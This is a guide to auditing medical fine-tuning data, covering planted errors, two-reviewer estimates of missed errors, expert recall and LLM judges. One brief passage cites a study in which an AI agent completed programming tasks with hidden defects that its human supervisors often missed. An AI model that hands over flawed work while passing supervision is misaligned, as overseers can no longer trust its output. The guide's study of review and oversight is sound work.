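The 1.8% found in the medical sample counts only the errors that reviewers noticed. To learn what share they notice, the auditor mixes planted errors into their reading, meaning wrong answers inserted for the purpose. If e is the error rate, r the reviewers' recall and f their false positive rate, then

share of rows flagged = e × r + (1 − e) × f

When a second expert checks every flagged row, f is close to zero, and the error rate is the share of rows confirmed as errors divided by recall. The reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, so recall is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 1.8% ÷ 0.6 = 3%, or 300 rows.

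Without that confirmation, even rare false alarms matter. If the reviewers had wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct rows, the same 1.8% would imply an error rate of only 2.2%. Imperfect recall also weakens the conclusion when reviewers find no errors: at 60% recall, finding none in 300 rows puts the error rate below about 1.7%, rather than 1%.

The corrected estimate has two sources of uncertainty, the nine errors found and the 60 plants caught. A standard approximation combines them on a logarithmic scale:

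standard error of log e ≈ √[(1 − 0.018) ÷ 9 + (1 − 0.6) ÷ 60] ≈ 0.34

Multiplying and dividing 3% by exp(1.96 × 0.34), which is about 1.95, gives an interval from 1.5% to 5.8%. The dataset may therefore contain 150 to 580 wrong rows, and the upper end is above the 5% warning line for broad misbehaviour.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having found only nine natural errors. Knowing the recall perfectly would only narrow the interval to 1.6–5.7%. Reading 2,000 rows and finding 36 errors would narrow it to 2.1–4.3%, so an auditor with more expert time should generally read more rows instead of planting more errors.

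### Making realistic planted errors

Auditors can copy the method Ma and colleagues used to build their benchmark, MedErrBench. They started from medical examination questions, kept the correct answer and randomly chose one plausible wrong option. With help from language models, they wrote two versions of a case note, one with the correct answer and one with the wrong option. In one example, the error is recommending a biopsy for suspected testicular torsion, which delays emergency surgery. Clinicians supplied real cases for kinds of error that the examinations didn't cover, such as anatomy and epidemiology in English.

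Researchers who were native speakers then removed unnatural wording and details that the language models had invented, and two clinicians reviewed every case. For question-and-answer data, an auditor would write both the correct and incorrect versions as answers in the style of the other rows. The correct versions show how often reviewers raise false alarms, but no reviewer should see both versions of the same case.

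The clinicians' review found that 7.5% of the English test items in MedErrBench were labelled with the wrong category of error. About 60% of these mislabelled items involved confusion between "management" and "treatment", and others included diagnosis errors labelled as management. The 7.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the medical answers were wrong.

The Arabic faults were more serious. Clinicians found problems in about 12% of items, including outdated procedures, corrections that didn't apply to the case and other medical inaccuracies. They flagged spelling mistakes in another 5% and found eight items in the wrong category. In Chinese, the two clinicians flagged 5% and 6.5% of items, mostly because the units of measurement didn't follow clinical usage.

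The correction is distorted if some of the planted errors are not really errors. Suppose 10 of the 100 planted medical errors were acceptable answers, and the reviewers rightly passed them. Recall would then be 60 out of 90, or 67%, and the estimated error rate would be 2.7% instead of 3%.

Planted errors can also be too crude. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to draft flawed solutions to difficult science questions, then asked experts to make the flaws subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The experts accepted only 33 of the 198 drafts unchanged. In another part of the project, four corrupted solutions reached the right answer by accident.

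Knowing that there are many errors may also change how reviewers read. Adding 100 rows with planted errors to the 500 medical rows, about 15 of which are already wrong, raises the share of wrong rows from about 3% to 19%. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians assess a model's answers to medical examination questions, and told them partway through that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, while the other clinicians' rate barely changed, from 53.7% to 54.1%.

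Planted errors are less conspicuous when they are spread across a longer reading list. The auditor has to record each one and delete them all before training, or the audit will add false answers to the data.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

A recall of 60% on planted errors doesn't guarantee 60% on natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared the two for a system that checks a model's answers to database questions. The researchers planted eight kinds of error from a checklist. Using checks that relied on an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, the system withheld 70–90% of the answers with planted errors, depending on the kind. Simpler rule-based checks caught every planted error of the kind they were meant to detect. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld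 at least a third of the correct answers before the researchers planted errors in them, so the figures for planted errors partly reflect a general tendency to reject answers.

The likely reason is that the planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks. An auditor can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and reviewers are probably good at finding these. Swapped exam options have a related weakness, since clinicians may recognise them as classic wrong answers from their own training.

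The share of planted errors caught also depends on which kinds are planted. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted seven kinds of error in an artificial dataset of scientific measurements, because real data has no labels showing which values are wrong. The method it tested caught every unit or scale error but only 78% of values copied wrongly from elsewhere.

Suppose the medical reviewers catch 90% of wrong drugs and 30% of wrong thresholds. Planting 50 of each gives a measured recall of 60%. But if 80% of the natural errors are wrong thresholds, the reviewers' recall on natural errors is only 42%, and the corrected error rate is 4.3% instead of 3%.

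Masimov and colleagues give some idea of a realistic mix of errors for guideline questions. Of 59 confirmed errors in model-written answers, 42% were wrong numerical thresholds, 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10% were fabricated attributions. Errors that reviewers have already confirmed in similar data are good models for new planted errors. The auditor should report recall separately for each kind of error.

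Collecting natural errors to test reviewers is harder than planting them, because someone has to establish that they are errors. *AtomCite* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, compared automatic labels with the judgements of two human readers. The labels were wrong for 7.2% of planted errors, but for 65.3% and 36.7% of items in two sets of supposedly natural errors. Once people had confirmed which natural errors were real, the tool caught over 97% of them. So natural errors aren't always harder to find than planted ones, but in a medical audit it is safer to assume they are and to treat the corrected 3% as possibly too low.

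### Comparing two reviewers' lists

An auditor can also estimate missed errors without planting any, by having two reviewers read the same rows independently and then comparing their lists. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who reinvented it in 1930 for waterfowl. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

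Suppose two doctors read the same 2,000 medical rows. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second doctor found 20 of the first doctor's 40, which suggests a recall of 50%. If the second doctor's 30 errors are half of all errors, there are 60:

total errors ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of shared errors. Together the doctors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 errors, so they missed about 10. The estimated error rate is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses Chapman's version of the formula, which is less biased in small samples:

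total errors ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 ÷ 21 − 1 ≈ 59.5

The usual 95% interval extends to about 70 errors, and the total can't be below the 50 already found.

This interval assumes that an error one doctor misses is no harder than average for the other, which is often false. Suppose the 2,000 rows also contain 40 errors about a rare disease that neither doctor knows well, and both miss all of them. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 60. But the true total would be 100, and the doctors would have missed 50 errors instead of 10.

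In general, let r₁ and r₂ be the two reviewers' chances of catching a given error. These chances vary from one error to the next, and on average

estimate ≈ true total × (mean of r₁ × mean of r₂) ÷ mean of (r₁ × r₂)

When both reviewers find the same errors hard, r₁ and r₂ rise and fall together. The mean of their product is then larger than the product of their means, and the estimate is too low. In the example, the mean recalls are 0.4 and 0.3 and the mean product is 0.2, so the estimate is 100 × 0.12 ÷ 0.2 = 60. Two doctors with the same training are therefore a poor pair. A physician and a pharmacist would probably miss fewer of the same errors, though neither can detect an error unless it contradicts something they know.

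False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. If 10 of the 40 rows the first doctor flagged were correct and the second doctor passed them, the estimate should be 30 × 30 ÷ 20 = 45 rather than 60. An adjudicator should therefore confirm the errors on both lists before anyone compares them.

Auditors should also keep each reviewer's list of errors, not just the totals, so that they can see which errors more than one reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method for when this overlap is unknown, but states that the estimate should be more precise when it is known. For audits in which many reviewers each read only part of the data, *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) proposes an estimator that ecologists use to count unseen species. Roughly, the more errors that only one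 reviewer has found, the more errors probably remain undetected. The method assumes that reviewers never flag a correct row.

Planted errors can be used to check the two-list estimate, and vice versa. If comparing the reviewers' lists suggests that they catch 80% of errors, but they catch only 50% of realistic planted errors, they probably miss the same kinds of errors.

### Error rates in published datasets

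Published audits give a rough idea of the error rate to expect, although they count different things. The lowest medical rate here comes from *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a set of questions about hospital discharge summaries. Expert reviewers revised 101 of the 8,036 answer choices marked correct, or 1.3%. They could check each answer against the patient's documents, so errors were easier to recognise than in general medical questions. The count includes only errors they noticed in questions they kept.

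*ClinicalBench* (2026) also asks questions about hospital records. An emergency physician rated 29.5% of its reference answers as outright wrong and another 19.5% as needing revision. These figures rest on one person's judgement, and they are less precise than figures from 241 separate questions would be, because the physician's 241 reviews covered only 120 different questions.

Expert authorship doesn't guarantee a low error rate either. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. They audited two samples of 300 questions, removing or revising likely problems after the first audit, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one reviewer's dissent counted as disagreement. The original reviewers didn't have to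 verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The selection process probably also raised the error rate. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key almost always passes that test. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review. If 3% of 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of them reached review, they would make up 16% of the 13,000.

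In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked all 2,500 questions of the same benchmark. They confirmed 668 as originally released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the total, but this is not the share of false answers, because some revisions fixed an ambiguous question or a faulty explanation, and an uncertain item may have needed a specialist whom the team didn't have.

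Recchia and colleagues had similar trouble interpreting disagreement on 319 medical exam questions, most of which they chose because GPT-4 got them wrong. For 97 of the questions, neither of two clinicians gave the official answer. That answer may have been wrong, the question may have been too hard, or the clinicians, who were mostly based in the UK, may have followed different practice from the American examiners.

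| Source | Material | Items checked | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EHRNote-ChatQA* | Questions on discharge summaries | All retained questions | 1.3% | Correct choices that experts revised |
| Masimov and colleagues | Model-written cardiology statements | Accepted statements, weighted sample | 3.2% | Wrong statements |
| Phan and colleagues | Expert-written questions in biology, chemistry and health | Targeted review of these subjects | About 18% | Expert disagreement |
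| Ye and colleagues | Medical risk scores | Whole test set, checked by models | At least 27% | Answers wrong or impossible to calculate |
| *ClinicalBench* | Questions on hospital records | 241 reviews of 120 questions | 29.5% | Answers outright wrong |
| *SALUS* | Database questions and queries | Random sample of 200 | 34.0% | Faulty tasks |

Data that has already been cleaned can still have a high error rate. Of the 68 faulty tasks in SALUS's sample, 47 remained unchanged after the benchmark's maintainers released a corrected version.

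These rates are too far apart for an auditor to borrow a figure from a similar dataset, and the 3% in the running example is towards the low end. It therefore makes sense to read the random sample in stages. If 27% of the rows were wrong, reviewers with 60% recall would find about eight errors in the first 50 rows, enough to justify sending the dataset back to its makers. At 3%, they would find about one and would need to read the other 450 rows in the sample.

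## Review by domain experts

The reviewers in the medical sample caught 60 of 100 planted errors. Other reviewers could do much better or worse, depending on whether they know the topic, what they can look up, how often errors occur and how the auditor combines their verdicts.

### Setting up the review

Each row should go to someone who works in its field. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, radiologists found about 79% of the errors, doctors from other specialties 66%, and people without medical training 38%. In the medical dataset, a paediatric pharmacist should read the infant doses and a cardiologist the rows on heart rhythm. Reviewers also need a way to decline rows outside their field, or they may guess.

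Seniority matters less consistently. Junior and senior radiologists did about equally well in that comparison. But in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in emergency reports, and residents caught 52–53% of them while more experienced radiologists caught 69–94%.

Reviewers need written criteria, because small changes in the instructions can greatly change the result. *One note in three* (2026) audited clinical notes AI systems had drafted from consultations, using other AI models to check each suspected error. With the same model and evidence, changing only the instruction moved the share of suspected errors the model upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. People may be less sensitive to wording, but doctors without criteria will each apply their own. The criteria should state which country's guidelines apply, as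 of what date, and whether a missing warning counts as an error.

Reviewers should record how serious an error is separately from whether the answer is wrong. The errors that *RadMatch* (2026) inserted into radiology reports were all meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who read the reports judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant.

Each reviewer also needs sources to check against, such as a dated guideline and a drug reference, and should note the passage that contradicts the row so that someone else can check the verdict more easily. A reviewer with good sources may still miss errors. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared model-written summaries with the original documents and found only 50.4% of the important omissions. The figure rose to 79.0% when a tool flagged possible omissions, but the higher figure counts every real omission the tool flagged,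 even if the clinician ignored it.

Two experts should read each row separately, without knowing who wrote it or seeing each other's verdicts or any tool's flags. A third expert, the adjudicator, then reads every row that either of them flagged. Requiring both to flag a row would miss many more errors. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of errors, at least one flags 84% of them, but both flag only 36%.

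The following verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Correct | A competent specialist would accept the answer as written |
| Wrong | No competent specialist would defend the answer after hearing the objection |
| Outdated | The answer was right under an earlier guideline |
| Unclear question | The right answer depends on facts missing from the prompt |
| Experts differ | Specialists still defend different answers after reading each other's reasons |
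| Outside my field | The reviewer cannot judge the row |

Only the adjudicator should assign the label "experts differ", because reviewers may otherwise choose it to avoid looking something up. Auditors should exclude rows with this label from the error rate and report their count beside it.

### Two doctors on MEDEC

The MEDEC benchmark shows how well doctors find subtle medical errors. Ben Abacha and colleagues assembled 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing exactly one error. Four annotators with medical backgrounds made 3,360 of them from examination questions by writing either the right answer or a wrong option into the case description. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems. Four medical students inserted errors into half of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

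Two doctors read 569 of the test texts between them. They had to decide whether each text contained an error, identify the faulty sentence and correct it. One doctor was right about whether a text contained an error 79.6% of the time, and the other 71.6%. They identified the right sentence in about two thirds of the texts that had an error.

| Type of error | Doctor 1: flagged the text | Doctor 1: named the sentence | Doctor 2: flagged the text | Doctor 2: named the sentence |
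|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Management (the next step in care) | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Treatment | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
| Choice of drug | 80% | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Organism causing the disease | 73% | 73% | 43% | 29% |

The last row is unreliable because the whole test set has only 18 errors of that type. The gap between detecting an error and locating it is more informative. Doctor 1 correctly judged whether a note contained an error for 76% of the hospital notes, but the score fell to 42% when the doctor also had to identify the wrong sentence. So in about a third of these notes, the doctor correctly reported an error but picked the wrong sentence. The doctor may have noticed a real contradiction but misjudged which statement was wrong.

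In one case, a woman has fatigue, stomach pain and a low blood count. The text says she had a test for blood in her stool, and the benchmark's correction is to refer her for an endoscopy. Doctor 1 flagged the text because the patient had not had follow-up for an earlier cervical smear, and Doctor 2 marked it correct. A score based only on flags would credit Doctor 1 with finding the error, even though Doctor 1 flagged the text for a different reason. An audit that records only "right" or "wrong" has the same weakness, so reviewers should always give a reason.

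The doctors also raised many false alarms. If their texts had the same mix of correct and wrong texts as the full test set, the published figures imply that they flagged roughly 22% and 28% of the correct ones. At those rates, Doctor 1 would flag about 240 of the 300 wrong medical rows and about 2,100 correct rows, so only about one flag in ten would mark a real error. Doctors who expected few errors would probably flag fewer rows, but an adjudicator would still be essential.

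The benchmark's scores for language models from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best accuracy, 70.2%, slightly below both doctors. OpenAI's o1-preview flagged about 95% of the errors, more than either doctor, but also about 62% of the correct texts. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues later obtained 74.1% from GPT-5 by adding ten similar solved cases to each prompt (*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, 2025).

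### What other experts catch

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers errors that occurred naturally. Two senior radiologists checked 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital and found errors in 4.6%, although other senior radiologists had already reviewed the reports in routine work. All the errors were visible in the text, such as a fracture recorded in the description but ruled out in the conclusion. Three more radiologists then read 300 of the faulty reports and found 45% to 67% of the errors. An error counted as found only if the radiologist also put it in the right category, so the radiologists probably noticed somewhat more.

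*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, cites a test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of planted errors and less senior ones caught 80.0%. The errors included spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, which take less medical judgement to spot than a wrong treatment. Human readers of the financial documents in FinED-Bench found 44% to 61% of errors.

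The lowest detection rates come from a task that closely resembles checking rows of fine-tuning data. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions.

| Source | Readers | What they looked for | Share found |
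|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, citing Biro and colleagues | Physicians | Planted errors in AI-drafted messages | 25–33% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Three radiologists | Natural errors in reports | 45–67% |
| *CARE* | Three clinicians | Important omissions from summaries | 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | Residents | Planted errors in emergency reports | 52–53% |
| Shen and colleagues | More experienced radiologists | The same planted errors | 69–94% |
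| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Two doctors | Planted clinical errors | About 71% and 81% |
| *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, citing Gertz and colleagues | Radiologists | Planted errors, including typing mistakes | 80–89% |

A recall of 60% is therefore a reasonable assumption for one careful doctor, but the range is wide enough that an auditor should measure recall for each team. Review can still help a great deal when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

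### Why readers miss errors

One reason is that people miss things they rarely encounter. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the women in the workflow had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

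The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect of rarity, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. Searching an image also differs from checking a dose against a reference. But an auditor should still allow for lower recall when errors are rare. In the medical sample, planted errors raised the share of wrong rows to 19%. Without them, recall for the remaining rows would drop from 60% to about 48% if it fell in the same proportion as the radiologists' recall.

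More frequent practice errors may help reviewers find more real errors, but may also lead them to raise more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search for simulated tumours, and added enough extra cases with a target that 44% of all cases contained one. In their experiment with the more realistic tumours, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report something, but no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting in an audit, since the adjudicator can reject them but never sees errors that both reviewers pass.

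The evidence on fatigue is fairly reassuring. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed readings of mammograms from about 1.07 million women by 360 experts. Detection of cancer didn't fall as the experts read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They became faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. A Norwegian study cited in the paper did find a small fall in detection, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

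The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, and knew that a missed cancer could harm a real woman. A contractor paid by the row has a reason to hurry. I would pay reviewers by the hour, let them choose their own breaks, and check whether they flag fewer rows late in a session.

Reviewers can miss errors in fluent text because nothing in it prompts them to look closer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, some of which it completed with hidden defects. They were often highly confident when they missed these defects, and they tended to run general checks that couldn't have exposed them. A doctor who only asks whether an answer sounds reasonable is making a similar general check.

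Seeing a row's answer first can also influence a reviewer's judgment. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' replies to patients came to resemble the drafts a language model had given them. For the most dangerous rows, reviewers can avoid this by answering the question before they see the row's answer. A pharmacist who has just looked up an infant dose and written down 15 mg per kilogram will notice that the row lists 50.

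### Measuring agreement

Low agreement can reveal unclear criteria or reviewers in the wrong field, but simple percentages are misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two doctors read all 10,000 medical rows and each flags 300, of which only 100 are the same. They agree on 96% of the rows, almost entirely because both passed most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

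Two doctors who each flag 3% of rows at random would agree on 94.2% of rows (0.97² + 0.03²). With an observed agreement of 96%, kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31, which is low.

Experts agree much better about errors when the evidence is in the text. The two senior radiologists in the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a kappa of 0.78 on whether a report contained an error, before they discussed their differences. *RadCLARE*, another study of errors in radiology reports, gives 0.77. Ahmed and colleagues report that the MEDEC doctors, who often had to rely on medical knowledge, agreed on only 69.0% of the 242 texts they both read. If each doctor flagged about half of the texts, that is a kappa of about 0.4.

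Reviewers' agreement can be low even on rows that a tool has flagged. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study of ten clinicians who judged whether an AI checker's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa. Reviews of flagged rows therefore still need criteria and adjudication.

### What a second reader adds and costs

Published reading times vary with the length of the text and the kind of error. Radiologists took 56–68 seconds per report in the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and at least 109 seconds in the one by Shen and colleagues. Clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*. Three minutes is a plausible average for a medical row if the reviewer has to look something up.

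The fastest reader in the test by Gertz and colleagues took 25.1 seconds and cost $0.42 per report, or about $60 an hour. At the high end, recruiters advertised $400 an hour to attorneys in 2026. If each row takes three minutes to review, it costs $3 at the lower rate and $20 at the higher one. Reading a 500-row sample once would then take 25 hours and cost $1,500 to $10,000.

A second reader costs as much as the first and finds fewer new errors. If reviewers earn $100 an hour, reading all 10,000 medical rows once costs $50,000.

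| Reading | New errors found | Cost per new error |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor, recall 60% | 180 | $278 |
| Second doctor, finds 60% of what the first missed | 72 | $694 |
| Second doctor, finds 30% of what the first missed | 36 | $1,389 |

The last row is probably closer to the truth for two similar doctors, because the errors one doctor misses are the hard ones. Chen and Howe cite experiments on searching for rare targets, in which two searchers together missed about as many targets as the better searcher did alone.

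British breast screening also uses two readers, with arbitration if they disagree. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* explains that both usually read each batch in the same order, so both could be tired when they reach the same cases. The trial reversed the order for one reader, with no effect. Different expertise is likely to help more than a different order. Having a pharmacist do the second reading, for only the 1,000 rows that give a dose, would cost $5,000 at the same rate and cover many of the errors most likely to hurt someone.

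### Google's method for choosing rows

Experts can also concentrate on the cases that are hardest for a model to tell apart. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google does this to train models that recognise unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a large collection of ads, for example as clickbait or harmless. The method then groups similar ads within each label and finds where groups with different labels overlap. It sends experts pairs of very similar ads from these overlaps that have different labels.

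Google fine-tunes the model on some of the experts' labels, tests it on the rest, and repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other or stops improving. Even policy experts disagree about some ads, so the researchers measure agreement with kappa instead of assuming that each ad has one true label.

A Google study compared a new method that uses expert labels with training on about 100,000 labels from non-expert crowd workers. The new method needed about 450 training examples for an easier task and 250 for a harder one, a reduction of 200 to 400 times. The 10,000-fold reduction in the study's title refers to larger models that Google uses in production. With the new method, the larger of the two models tested, which has 3.25 billion parameters, improved from a kappa of 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder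 one. The smaller model hardly changed.

The method would be harder to apply to factual errors. Clickbait has a recognisable style, whereas a right and a wrong dose can differ by one digit. If the model makes the same systematic mistake as a contractor, it will label all the similar rows "correct", and no conflicting pair will reach an expert. Krause and Chang found that experts' labels reliably beat the crowd's only when the experts' kappa was above 0.8, far above the MEDEC doctors' agreement. They also aimed to train a classifier from a few good examples, while an auditor has to find the wrong rows among all 10,000.

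Searching for conflicting neighbours is still useful. If two rows give different doses of the same drug for the same kind of patient, an expert should see both, because at least one may be wrong. The auditor can't estimate an error rate from such rows, so the random sample is still necessary.

### When agreement is misleading

Two reviewers can agree because they are making the same mistake. Doctors who trained under the same guideline may all accept a rule that has since changed. Discussion can make this worse if a junior reviewer defers to a senior one, so the adjudicator should see the written reasons without the names. In the carefully made reference standard from the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, any error that both senior radiologists overlooked counted as correct text, so a reader who noticed it would have received no credit.

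Reviewers who paste rows into a language model and return its output create the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose two doctors do this with the same model, which finds 180 of the 300 wrong medical rows. Their lists are identical, so the two-list formula estimates 180 × 180 ÷ 180 = 180 errors in total, which implies that none were missed, although 120 were. The organisation has also paid expert rates for a check it could have run itself for far less.

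Asking for a source passage with every "wrong" verdict helps the auditor detect reviewers who rely on a model, but a model can supply the passage too, and rows that the reviewer approves come without one. The auditor should therefore also plant errors that current models are known to accept. A reviewer who catches the ordinary planted errors but misses nearly all of these may be relying on a model. Very short reading times and near-identical wording from different reviewers are also warning signs. If the organisation allows reviewers to use a model, they should record their own verdict first, so that the auditor can tell what they found without it.

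## Screening every row with a language model

One doctor would charge about $50,000 to read all 10,000 medical rows, while a language model can read them for less than $100. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of open models on *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, using hardware priced at $2 an hour per chip. Even the most expensive model cost less than one cent per question. At that price, an LLM judge can read every row several times. The larger cost is having experts check the flagged rows, at about $5 each, so a judge that raises many false alarms soon becomes expensive.

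### What the judge should return

An auditor can ask the judge for a verdict, a numerical score or the exact sentence that is wrong. A verdict alone can be right for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues gave models GPT-4's answers to difficult medical exam questions and asked whether each answer was flawed and, if so, how. Another model then compared the stated flaw with a clinician's description of the flaw.

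| Reader | Flawed answers flagged | Right flaw named | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% | 5% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 36% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 30% | 2% |
| One clinician | 44% | 34% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 5% | 0% |

If the judge has to quote the faulty sentence, a simple program can confirm that the words occur in the row, and the expert knows where to look. In their prompt for financial documents, He and colleagues asked for the type of error, the exact text and a short explanation.

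A score lets the auditor choose how suspicious a row must be before an expert reads it, but some models are bad at scoring. Warner and colleagues found Gemini 3 Flash an excellent judge in other formats but "far too lenient" when giving numerical scores. One of their prompts instead asks four true-or-false questions, such as whether the answer contains a critical error. It is sensible to ask the model for a quotation, a reason and a probability together, and to test whether the probabilities separate right rows from wrong ones.

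The auditor also has to decide whether to check for every kind of error in one prompt or use a separate prompt for each. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted 33 flaws in descriptions of climate-policy research. GPT-4o found 24 of them with a single prompt and 29 with a separate prompt for each of 11 kinds of flaw. But He and colleagues found that separate prompts also produce more false alarms. On whole documents, separate prompts raised the average recall of several small models from 28% to 37% but cut precision from 37% to 16%. Separate prompts therefore suit the rows where a missed error is most dangerous, such as those that give a dose.

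### Reference texts and the judge's own answer

Without reference texts, a judge can notice only errors that conflict with what it learned in training. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest how much a reference could help. A model given the correct solution beside the flawed one located the first error in 74% of hard science problems and 93% of mathematics problems, compared with 65% and 75% at best without the correct solution.

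Solved examples help by showing the judge what acceptable text looks like. When Ahmed and colleagues tested this on MEDEC, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 28% of correct texts with no examples, 24% with ten random examples and 21% with the ten most similar cases.

For a medical audit, the best reference is a dated collection of guidelines that the experts have approved. A judge with web access could find newer material, but it could also find an obsolete guideline or the page where the contractor got the error. The judge should report when the references don't cover a point, because otherwise it may treat the gap as support. It may also depart from the references when they do cover a point. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer models could correct poor reference answers from their own knowledge, which helps when the reference is wrong but makes it harder to tell whether a verdict is based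 on the reference.

Like a human reviewer, the judge should answer the question before it sees the row's answer. If a strong model's independent answer differs from the supplied one, the supplied answer is suspect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts found that more than half of the rejected model answers they reviewed had been rejected because of faults in the benchmarks, and all six benchmarks they audited had such faults. A difference is weaker evidence of an error in medicine than in physics, because medical questions often have several acceptable answers.

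The judge should attempt each question more than once. GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the corrected physics problems at least once in four attempts, but a single attempt is less reliable than that figure suggests. If the judge's answers to a medical question contradict each other, the auditor should treat its verdict on that row as uncertain.

### A prompt and a graded row

In the first step, the judge sees only the question and the guideline passages. It answers the question and lists the facts and warnings that a safe answer must contain. In the second step, it receives the row's answer with a prompt such as this:

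> You are checking one training example for medical errors. Below are the question, a proposed answer, your own earlier answer and passages from current guidelines. Most proposed answers are correct. Do not mark an answer wrong because you would have worded it differently or chosen another acceptable treatment.
>
> 1. Copy, word for word, any sentence that no competent specialist would defend. If there is none, write "none".
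> 2. Explain the error in one sentence and quote the passage that contradicts it. If no passage covers the point, say so.
> 3. List any missing warning or exception that could lead to harm.
> 4. State the worst plausible harm to a patient who believed the answer.
> 5. If the question lacks information needed to answer it, say what is missing.
> 6. Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is wrong.

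The following invented row shows what the result might look like.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | My doctor has prescribed methotrexate tablets for my rheumatoid arthritis. How should I take them? |
| Proposed answer | Take 10 mg once a day, ideally at the same time each day. Your doctor will probably add folic acid to reduce side effects, and you will need regular blood tests. |
| Judge's own answer | Take the prescribed dose once a week, on the same day each week. |
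| Faulty sentence | "Take 10 mg once a day, ideally at the same time each day." |
| Explanation | Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate weekly; the guideline passage says "once a week". |
| Missing warning | Contact a doctor promptly about a fever or sore throat. |
| Worst harm | Fatal damage to the bone marrow |
| Missing information | None |
| Probability wrong | 99 |

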